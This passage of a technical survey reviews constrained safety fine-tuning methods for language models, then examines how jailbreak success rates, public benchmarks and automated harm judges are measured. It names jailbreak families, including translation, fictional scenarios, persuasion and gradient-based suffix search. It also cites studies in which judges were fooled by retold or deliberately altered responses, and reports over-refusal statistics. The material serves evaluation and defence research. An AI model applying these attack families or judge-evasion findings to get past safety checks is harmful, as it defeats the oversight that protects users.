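Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the result can fall short of the best reward and how far it can exceed the cost threshold. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The rest depends on the number of safety labels and on how well the comparison data covers possible responses. A variant that collects new comparisons during training removes the dependence on the original data's coverage. Both bounds also grow with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is so large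 for a language model that the bounds give little practical assurance.

Du and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 on a single GH200 GPU. They also continued training the λ = 2 model in an adaptive run, with a released Beaver cost model replacing the annotators. This run had 20 training steps and took under an hour on four GPUs.

The paper reports that the adaptive run greatly improved on the fixed-λ model, but its tables are hard to reconcile with that. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the adaptive run at its chosen threshold of 1.495 scored −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness. The fixed model with λ = 3 scored 10.60 and 0.14 with the same scorers. At a threshold of 1.5, only 0.005 higher, the adaptive run's helpfulness score was −4.26. Such a large difference looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the threshold.

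Both the Beaver scorers and GPT-4 still rated Beaver-v3 above Du and colleagues' models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Du and colleagues' models did better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. SACPO's lead over Safe RLHF in Wachi and colleagues' results may therefore depend on the test, particularly on whether it measures helpfulness with harmless prompts.

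The proof by Du and colleagues applies to a policy picked at random from all the training rounds, but developers normally release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses an example to show why this matters. In a simplified version, one update changes x to raise the product xy, while another changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous steps of size 0.1 make the pair spiral outwards. After 100 steps it is about 64% further from the solution than at the start, although the positions partly cancel when averaged. The policy and λ can circle in a similar way. The KL term, which the example leaves out, should dampen the movement, but Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't guarantee that the last policy converges.

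Li and colleagues' optimistic method makes a provisional update to both the policy and λ. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update, with the policy responding to the provisional λ and λ responding to the provisional policy. The basic version needs two policy updates per round. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, which can represent only some distributions, they prove that the last policy gets close to the best one, with an error that depends on the network and on the estimates used in training. They claim the algorithm and these proofs as their contributions, and the proofs concern convergence rather than measured harmfulness.

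### Fewer rounds and fewer models

One-shot dualization, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, avoids alternating between updates to the policy and λ. As Du and colleagues describe it, the method uses the dual function to find λ from the reference model's responses, then trains the policy once with that value. It still involves training three models: the final policy and either a reward model and a cost model, or a helpful policy and a safe policy. Li and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes training will reach the exact best policy for the chosen λ. If training falls short, the policy may miss the cost limit, and the method has no further update to correct it.

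SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) removes the reward model, the cost model and the search for λ. When the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps their labels so that the safe response becomes the preferred one. It then trains a single model on the edited data with ordinary DPO. However, the developer can no longer set a numerical limit on average cost.

SafeDPO did much worse than Primal-Dual DPO in Du and colleagues' experiments. Du and colleagues left out an extra round of supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues had used, so that every method would start from the same model. This may have put SafeDPO at a disadvantage.

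### Applying λ while the model generates

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) introduces LARA, which also finds λ from the reference model's responses but does not change the model's weights. Instead, it uses best-of-N sampling, generating 20 responses to each prompt and returning the one with the highest R − λC. This only approximates the formula, which would sometimes choose a lower-scoring response.

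The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. To find λ, they generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. For Llama, λ depended on the threshold as follows.

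| Cost threshold | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

Near the strictest threshold the method can meet, tightening the threshold by a quarter of a point raises the multiplier λ tenfold. No value of λ meets a threshold of −5, because the method can only choose among responses that the reference model already generates.

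The researchers trained the cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels to fix its zero point, so these thresholds don't separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The researchers compared the Llama methods on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. According to the Beaver scorers, LARA with best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and similarly harmless, while Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of the two qualities. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scorers. The effect may also have been too small to detect, since raising λ from zero to the chosen value lowered the average cost only from −3.50 to −4.13.

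LARA also works with methods that apply the combined score as the model chooses each token. All the methods of this kind that were tested gave less helpful responses than the fine-tuned starting model.

### Computing costs and test prompts

| Method | Models trained | How it sets λ | Prompts used to test harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updates between rounds of DPO | BeaverTails |
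| SACPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Trial of several values | 83 red-team prompts |
| P-SACPO | Helpful policy, very safe policy | Mixing proportions replace λ | 83 red-team prompts |
| Primal-Dual DPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Fixed, or updated in a short run | PKU-SafeRLHF test set |
| LARA | Reward model, cost model | Calculated from sampled responses | BeaverTails |

The number of trained models doesn't account for all the resources a method needs. Primal-Dual DPO's adaptive run also needs a cost model, although Du and colleagues could use an existing one. LARA avoids training the policy for safety but generates 20 responses to every prompt and scores each of them twice. For a heavily used model, that could soon take more compute than a few hours of fine-tuning.

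None of the main experiments with these methods measured how often an attacker could jailbreak the finished model. The tests of C-DPO, Primal-Dual DPO and LARA used prompts from existing public datasets, so their results concern ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues begin their paper by saying that current models are vulnerable to "strategically designed adversarial inputs", but their main test contains no attack designed for C-DPO. Wachi and colleagues describe their 83 red-team prompts as likely to produce unsafe responses, but don't separate disguised requests from plain ones. Even if some were jailbreaks, the researchers took them from an earlier study and didn't adapt them to SACPO.

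LARA might have an advantage against jailbreaks, since its cost model checks finished responses and could catch a harmful one however the request was worded. But the researchers chose λ using prompts from BeaverTails and acknowledge that it may not suit a different mix. If a jailbreak makes all 20 responses harmful, LARA will still return one of them.

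## Limits on average harm and limits on the worst responses

Safe RLHF and most of its successors limit the average cost, and a model can meet that limit while being unsafe on some prompts. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, with a cost of −1 on 90 of them and 5 on the other 10. The average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero, but a tenth of the responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation", because the safe responses offset the unsafe ones.

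### Rectifying before or after averaging

Whether a rectified penalty detects this problem depends on whether rectifying comes before or after averaging. Rectifying the average gives max(−0.4, 0) = 0, so there is no penalty. Rectifying each cost first turns the 90 negative costs into zeros and leaves the ten 5s unchanged, so the average is 0.5, which is a violation.

For any costs C and any threshold d,

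max(E[C] − d, 0) ≤ E[max(C − d, 0)].

This holds because max(C − d, 0) is never smaller than C − d or zero, so its average can't be smaller than E[C] − d or zero. The two sides are equal only when all the costs lie on the same side of d. In the example they differ by 0.5. Averaging the raw costs lets the 90 safe responses contribute −0.9, which more than offsets the 0.5 from the unsafe ones. Rectifying each cost before averaging makes the safe responses contribute zero instead.

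The right-hand side is zero only if the policy never gives a response with a cost above d, so requiring it to be zero limits every response. Dai and colleagues started with this constraint and gave it up, and Du and colleagues also consider it hard to solve with neural networks.

A penalty on each rectified cost is a softer version of the same limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which sets limits on individual examples in supervised fine-tuning, connects this kind of relaxation to the slack variables of older machine learning methods. A slack variable is the amount by which one example may exceed its limit, and the training objective penalises the total slack. The smallest slack a response needs is max(C − d, 0), so penalising slack amounts to penalising each rectified cost.

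### RePO and a limit on every response

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, aims for a policy whose cost is at most zero for every prompt in the dataset and every response it can give. They prove that finding the best such policy is equivalent to solving

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R] − β · KL − λ · E[max(C, 0)].

If a policy sometimes gives a response with a positive cost, the penalty grows without limit as λ rises, so the minimum over λ is minus infinity. If it never does, the penalty is zero for every λ, and the objective is just the reward minus the KL term. Maximising over policies therefore picks the one with the highest reward minus KL term among those that never give a response with a positive cost.

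The theorem is less useful for real language models, which normally give every possible string a nonzero probability. If any possible response to a prompt in the dataset is harmful, no such model meets the condition exactly, and every policy scores minus infinity. RePO avoids this in practice by capping λ.

RePO's training step resembles Safe RLHF's, except that RePO splits the batch by cost. It trains responses with a cost of zero or less on reward alone, and the others on Safe RLHF's combination of reward and cost. The split uses the cost of the whole response because a token's cost advantage is only relative, so a token can be less harmful than usual in a response that is still unsafe.

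RePO then updates the penalty weight:

λ_new = min(λ_old + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max).

In the 100-prompt example, with α at 0.1, each update adds 0.05 to λ. Safe RLHF would lower λ here because the average cost is within the limit. RePO never lowers λ, so λ stops rising only when a batch contains no unsafe responses or when λ reaches its cap, which was 15 for one model and 80 for the other. At the cap, λ works as a fixed penalty weight.

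To demonstrate safety compensation, Peng and colleagues selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint brought little improvement, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and with other sets of prompts. Late in training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under RePO.

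The main comparison used Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
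| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below the limit, yet the cost model still classifies 9.4% of its responses as unsafe. RePO's average cost is only slightly lower, but it produces unsafe responses less than half as often. One would expect this pattern from penalising each unsafe response.

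RePO and the Safe RLHF baselines differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone. Their Alpaca baseline is the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues trained with their own settings. Peng and colleagues trained the Llama baseline themselves, but with a policy learning rate 40% as high as RePO's. They also scaled RePO's reward objective down to a tenth or a twentieth, which puts more emphasis on cost, and they list no such scaling for the baseline. SACPO's Llama model missed even the average limit, so we can learn little from its result about the weakness of averages. Rectification probably helps, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from it.

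### Testing the average on held-out prompts

Developers can only estimate average harm from a sample of prompts, so a model may also seem to meet an average limit because those prompts happened to be easy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that sets some prompts aside and accepts the trained model only if it passes a test on them.

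HC-RLHF trains with an adjustable multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, but under a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. The extra margin makes the model more likely to pass the final test. The algorithm then scores responses to the held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

sample average + t · (standard deviation) / √m.

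Here m is the number of held-out prompts, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts. For a 10% risk, t is about 1.3. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

In the 100-prompt example, the costs have a standard deviation of 1.8. With 20 held-out prompts in the same proportions, the bound is 0.15 and the model fails the test. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is −0.33 and the same model passes, although it is still unsafe on a tenth of them. More data makes the estimate of the average cost more precise, but the test does not limit the cost of any individual response.

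Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is no higher than the accepted risk. They assume the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for a large sample. Their proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe, but it guarantees nothing about the original model, which a developer might release after getting that result.

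The limit is also hard to interpret. The researchers trained their cost model without Safe RLHF's label terms, so guaranteeing an average cost below zero doesn't mean that the average response is safe.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and an accepted risk of 10%, every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This fits the theorem, but even with a true failure rate of 9.5%, about one such experiment in 20 would show no failures. The trials also can't show whether the test catches unsafe models, because none of the models exceeded the limit.

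A comparison on Llama-3.2-3B used five thresholds from 0 to −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time.

### Averaging over the worst responses

A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of responses, is stricter than a limit on the overall average but looser than a limit on every response. In the 100-prompt example, the average cost is 5 for the worst 10% of responses, 2 for the worst 20%, 0.2 for the worst half, and −0.4 for all responses. If the average cost of the worst 10% is within the limit, at least 90% of all responses must also be within it.

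CVaR has a second formula that suits training better because it needs no sorting. If a is the share of responses that count as the worst,

CVaR = min over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / a.

With a at 20%, the best η in the example is −1, which gives −1 + 0.6/0.2 = 2. The formula uses the same rectified cost as RePO, but RePO's threshold is fixed, while CVaR's moves to where the worst share of responses begins.

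*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR as one option in a broader method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. If 100 costs from each model were sorted from the safest response to the most harmful, the policy's cost would ideally be no higher than the reference model's at any rank. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.

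RAD trains for a weaker condition. At each rank it measures how far the policy has lowered the cost, counting any increase as zero, and it requires the average drop to reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments. Suppose a policy lowers the cost by 12 at 90 of 100 ranks and raises it by 20 at the ten worst. The average counted drop is 10.8, so the policy meets the requirement even though its worst responses have become more harmful. In RePO, rectifying stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but in RAD it stops increases in cost from counting against the policy. The full guarantee therefore holds only if these increases vanish. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the increases typically approach zero near the end of training.

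Developers can also weight the ranks. With all the weight on the worst tenth, RAD targets the CVaR of that tenth, while with equal weights it targets the average.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each. Their own cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for RAD with the CVaR weighting. RAD with equal weights reached 92%, and a version focused on a single rank reached 88%, so comparing distributions isn't enough by itself to beat a limit on average cost. The CVaR version made the worst responses safer, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, and the reward model usually rated its responses as less helpful.

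The right share of worst responses to focus on may depend on how people use the model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes this share as an extra input, so a developer can change the share without retraining. A small network turns the chosen share into a mixture of weight adjustments, and another predicts the threshold η. The policy needs about 1% more parameters.

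Most of their reported results come from Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. On a safety task scored by the negative of a Beaver cost model, their policy averaged 8.54 over its worst 20% of responses. A model trained for that share scored 8.58, while one trained for the worst 90% scored only 5.57. Even over the worst 80% of responses, the model trained for the worst 10% scored higher than the one trained for the worst 90% (9.14 against 8.74). On this task there was little reason to choose any setting but the most cautious, perhaps because the score measured only harm and not helpfulness.

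Liu, Wu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. This measure detects prompts that occasionally get a terrible response, but it can miss prompts that always get one. If each prompt in the 100-prompt example always gets a response with the same cost, the measure is −0.4 for any share of worst responses. RAD pools the responses to all prompts, so the worst tenth still has an average cost of 5.

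### Finding rare bad responses during training

Whatever the penalty, reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it. As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer, so training has fewer chances to correct them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad responses.

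The second model learns to favour responses that have a low reward but that the policy might still give. Its target is proportional to

π(y|x) · exp(−b · R(x, y)),

where b sets how strongly it prefers low rewards. Suppose the policy gives a bad response with a reward of −5 once in 1,000 times and otherwise gives a good one with a reward of 5. With b at 1, the bad response makes up about 96% of the target. RePULSe samples from the second model, reweights the samples to match the target more closely and lowers the policy's probability of producing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside.

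In a small test with a single prompt and two-token responses, standard methods quickly reduced the probability of offensive words but then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues also trained SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. Every method used the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of very bad responses, particularly where those responses were already rare.

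RePULSe's advantage may depend on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training slower to converge, it did much worse than standard methods that had twice as many updates. The second model is also a risk because it is meant to produce bad responses, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do harm if someone leaked or stole it.

### When an attacker chooses the prompts

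These stricter limits still cover only prompts drawn from the training distribution, D, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge for HC-RLHF. Their guarantee assumes prompts still come from D after release, and they note that it can weaken if users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

A limit on CVaR does protect against modest changes in how often users send each prompt. If the CVaR pools all prompts and users send no prompt more than k times as often as it appears in D, the average cost after release can't exceed the average over the worst 1/k of responses under D. In the example, if users send the ten unsafe prompts five times as often, those prompts make up half of the total and the average cost rises from −0.4 to 2, which equals the CVaR for the worst 20%.

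Jailbreak prompts are a much larger change. If an attacker's prompt is a million times as common after release as it was in D, the bound depends on the worst millionth of responses, which nobody can estimate from a few thousand test prompts. If the prompt never appears in D, there is no bound. Even a policy that met RePO's condition perfectly would have a guarantee only for the prompts in its dataset.

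The guarantees also depend on the cost model. HC-RLHF's test accounts for sampling error, but if the cost model misses a kind of harm, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Rectifying each cost makes mistakes near the threshold more serious. If the cost model assigns a harmful response a cost of −0.1, RePO trains on its reward alone and may make the response more likely, whereas a linear penalty would still favour responses with lower costs. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at zero, which leaves no margin for such mistakes.

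The cost model normally isn't running when the policy answers, so an attacker only needs to find a kind of harmful response that it failed to penalise during training. The cost model is also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Peng and colleagues used it to score their main test set, but they doubted its accuracy on four other sets, which include malicious instructions and requests for hateful speech, so they used GPT-4o to judge those. GPT-4o's ratings in the table come mostly from those four sets. RePO does better in these ratings, but the prompts are largely plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

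Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested RAD on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Two versions whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst ranks had larger leads. One won 30.4% and lost 20.7%, and the other won 28.0% and lost 19.9%. With equal weights, RAD won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. Emphasising the worst responses may therefore help on unfamiliar prompts, but these comparisons don't give an attack success rate, and the prompts were a fixed set rather than attacks aimed at RAD.

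Zhao and colleagues ran an automated attack, a gradient-based search for text to add to a prompt. They ran 250 search steps on each of ten held-out prompts, then sampled 1,000 responses to each altered prompt. The attack counted as successful if any of the 1,000 scored below the threshold for a very bad response. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, and the larger model benefited most when training put more weight on suppressing bad responses. With only ten prompts, though, each one accounts for ten percentage points of a model's rate. The reward model used in training also scored these responses, so the scores weren't an independent check.

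## How resistance to jailbreak prompts is tested

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per attacked prompt, and their models would probably have looked much safer with only one. Anyone comparing two rates therefore needs to know how researchers measured each one.

### The choices behind a success rate

A tester chooses a set of harmful requests, a family of attacks to disguise them, the number of attempts per request, the model's text-generation settings, a judge, and a rule for combining the judge's verdicts into one percentage.

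How replies are pooled can change the result several-fold. Suppose the customer in the bookshop example asks for the endings of 200 novels, five times each, and 40 of the 1,000 replies give an ending away. If those 40 replies cover 30 different novels, the attack succeeded on 4% of attempts and 15% of requests. Either figure could appear in a paper as the attack success rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. If the quantities aren't comparable, a larger sample can't fix the comparison. They liken this mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

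The choice of attack can almost entirely decide whether a model appears robust. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks on Llama-2-7B. An attack that used a second language model to rewrite the prompts succeeded on 0% of requests, as did a popular hand-written template. A gradient-based search succeeded on 3%, and a random search helped by a hand-tuned template succeeded on 90%.

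Seemingly minor technical settings can also change an attack's measured success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one gradient-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% when the model had a system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and fell to 47% without one. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing the number of tokens the model generates could shift the success rate by up to 30% when the judge only looked for certain phrases.

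Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, varied the number of attempts and the judge. On the model Vicuna-7B, an attack that rephrases requests succeeded 64% of the time and one that uses fictional scenarios succeeded 32%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five candidate responses per request, the success rate fell to 16% for rephrasing and rose to 66% for fictional scenarios. The change also left the rephrasing attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

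Researchers compared three judges on eight attacks against three small models, with 50 harmful requests each. The first judge only checks that a response contains no standard refusal phrase. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that follows written scoring instructions.

| Attack family | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
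| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks according to two of the judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker either. The classifier found no successes for fictional scenarios, so it isn't simply more lenient than the language model judge. Nobody has checked the language model judge's verdicts against independent human labels in this setting, so they can't serve as ground truth for the other judges.

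### Four public benchmarks

Benchmarks fix some of these choices so that results from different papers can be compared. Four benchmarks, all from 2023 and 2024, appear often in research on safety training.

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Just over half are new and the rest come from older collections. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for help with running a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations. Llama-3-70B judges whether an attack succeeded, and the benchmark records how many queries and tokens the attack used. The rules forbid attackers to use the judge while searching for prompts, so that they can't tune their prompts to it.

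The harmless requests help detect models that resist attacks by refusing nearly everything. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%, so some of Llama-2's resistance to attacks may come from a general tendency to refuse. Chao and colleagues call this comparison a simple sanity check, and they flag a defence only if it makes a model refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests.

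HarmBench is larger, with 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve an image. The text behaviours consist of 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with a supporting document. The last group is meant to be more realistic, because a search engine couldn't easily supply the answers. Developers may tune their methods on 100 behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test. A fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B judges most text responses, and a separate program checks for copied text. Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to run 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence consistently worked well.

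Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were more concerned with whether a response would help an attacker. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, each with a factual answer that a judge can check. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

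(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with ratings of 4 and 3 gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal gets zero, and so does a vague and implausible answer. The average of these scores isn't an attack success rate. If every response scores 0.3, the average is 0.3, but a tester who counts only scores above 0.5 as successes will report 0%.

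Souly and colleagues checked their StrongREJECT scoring instructions against human ratings of 1,361 responses to 17 types of jailbreak. A method that looks for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39. StrongREJECT had an average error of 0.01 and a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers also found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which helps explain why judges that look only for refusals overrate the responses.

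The fourth benchmark, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023), measures over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless question can look dangerous. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and others ask about violence in video games. Another 200 prompts are similar but unsafe, to catch models that answer everything. The researchers labelled each response by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Partial refusal covers responses that lecture the user and then answer anyway.

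In 2023, Llama-2-70B with its original system message fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the message, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The model is now obsolete, but the comparison shows that changing the system message can greatly affect over-refusal without any training. A study of safety fine-tuning therefore needs to use the same system message before and after training.

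By 2026 no single benchmark had replaced these four, and researchers still use them. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested RAD on HarmBench, and Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Several newer collections address particular weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues recommend AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and CoCoNot, which includes 1,306 prompts similar to XSTest's. They also note that the common benchmarks consist mainly of short English requests with no earlier conversation, so a good score is little evidence of how a model handles other languages or longer conversations.

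*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) introduced two collections after an audit of automated judges on HarmBench requests. ReliableBench contains the behaviours that judges rate more consistently, and JudgeStressTest contains responses that judges get wrong. Testing only on ReliableBench should make results less noisy, but it may leave out subtle harms such as propaganda, which are harder to judge.

The age of these public prompts is also a problem, because developers have had two or three years to train on them or on similar ones. Beyer and colleagues trained a model against attacks on one dataset and found that it looked more robust when they tested it on the same dataset or a similar one.

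### When the judge is wrong

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 47 or 48 of the 950 harmless ones. The reported rate is about 9%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged responses are harmless.

In general, if p is the true share of harmful responses, s is the share of them that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless responses that it flags, then

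reported rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f.

Because of the second term, even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of 5% with this judge. If safety training cut the true rate fivefold, from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from about 9% to 6%.

A tester who knows s and f can solve the formula for p, but those two rates change with the kind of text the judge reads. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four widely used judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and then on versions that a language model had retold as stories. People who labelled the retold versions agreed completely with the original labels, but the judges' error rates changed.

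| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Missed, as stories | Flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, or 12 more responses, which is less likely to be noise. When Eiras and colleagues altered the responses to deceive the judges, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original text, missed every harmful response.

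A model fine-tuned with a penalty on harm may learn to apologise more as well as to behave more safely. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied 11 language models as judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges into a jury reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Much of the evidence for Safe RLHF and its successors comes from GPT-4 comparing pairs of responses, so some of the measured gain in harmlessness could be a gain in politeness, though nobody has measured how much.

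Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge with a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge on more than five million responses. The gap between the attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to 25% for specific attacks and by up to 24% between models that were all derived from Mistral 7B. The choice of judge can therefore make two fine-tuned versions of one model appear to differ in robustness.

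*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports even worse results for automated judges. The researchers attacked four open models, kept 6,642 responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless. A stricter human standard probably doesn't explain the gap, since the annotators counted even partial compliance as harmful and didn't require the information to be correct. On a balanced subset, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

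This near-chance result may not hold for judges in general, because every response in the audit had already triggered one judge, which largely excluded easy cases such as plain refusals. When one judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, another is likely to make the same mistake. The result applies best to attacks that generate many candidates and keep the one the judge scores highest, because this search selects for the judge's mistakes.

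The audit suggests correcting a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In the example above, the precision is 49%, so the correction lowers the reported 9% to 4.5%. This is much closer to the true 5%, but slightly too low because it omits the harmful responses the judge missed.

Judge models also have built-in definitions of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their built-in definition. A developer who trains a cost model on an unusual definition of harm, perhaps for a medical assistant, can't assume that a judge will apply that definition just because the instructions include it.

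### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time can therefore still be easy to break for anyone who keeps asking.

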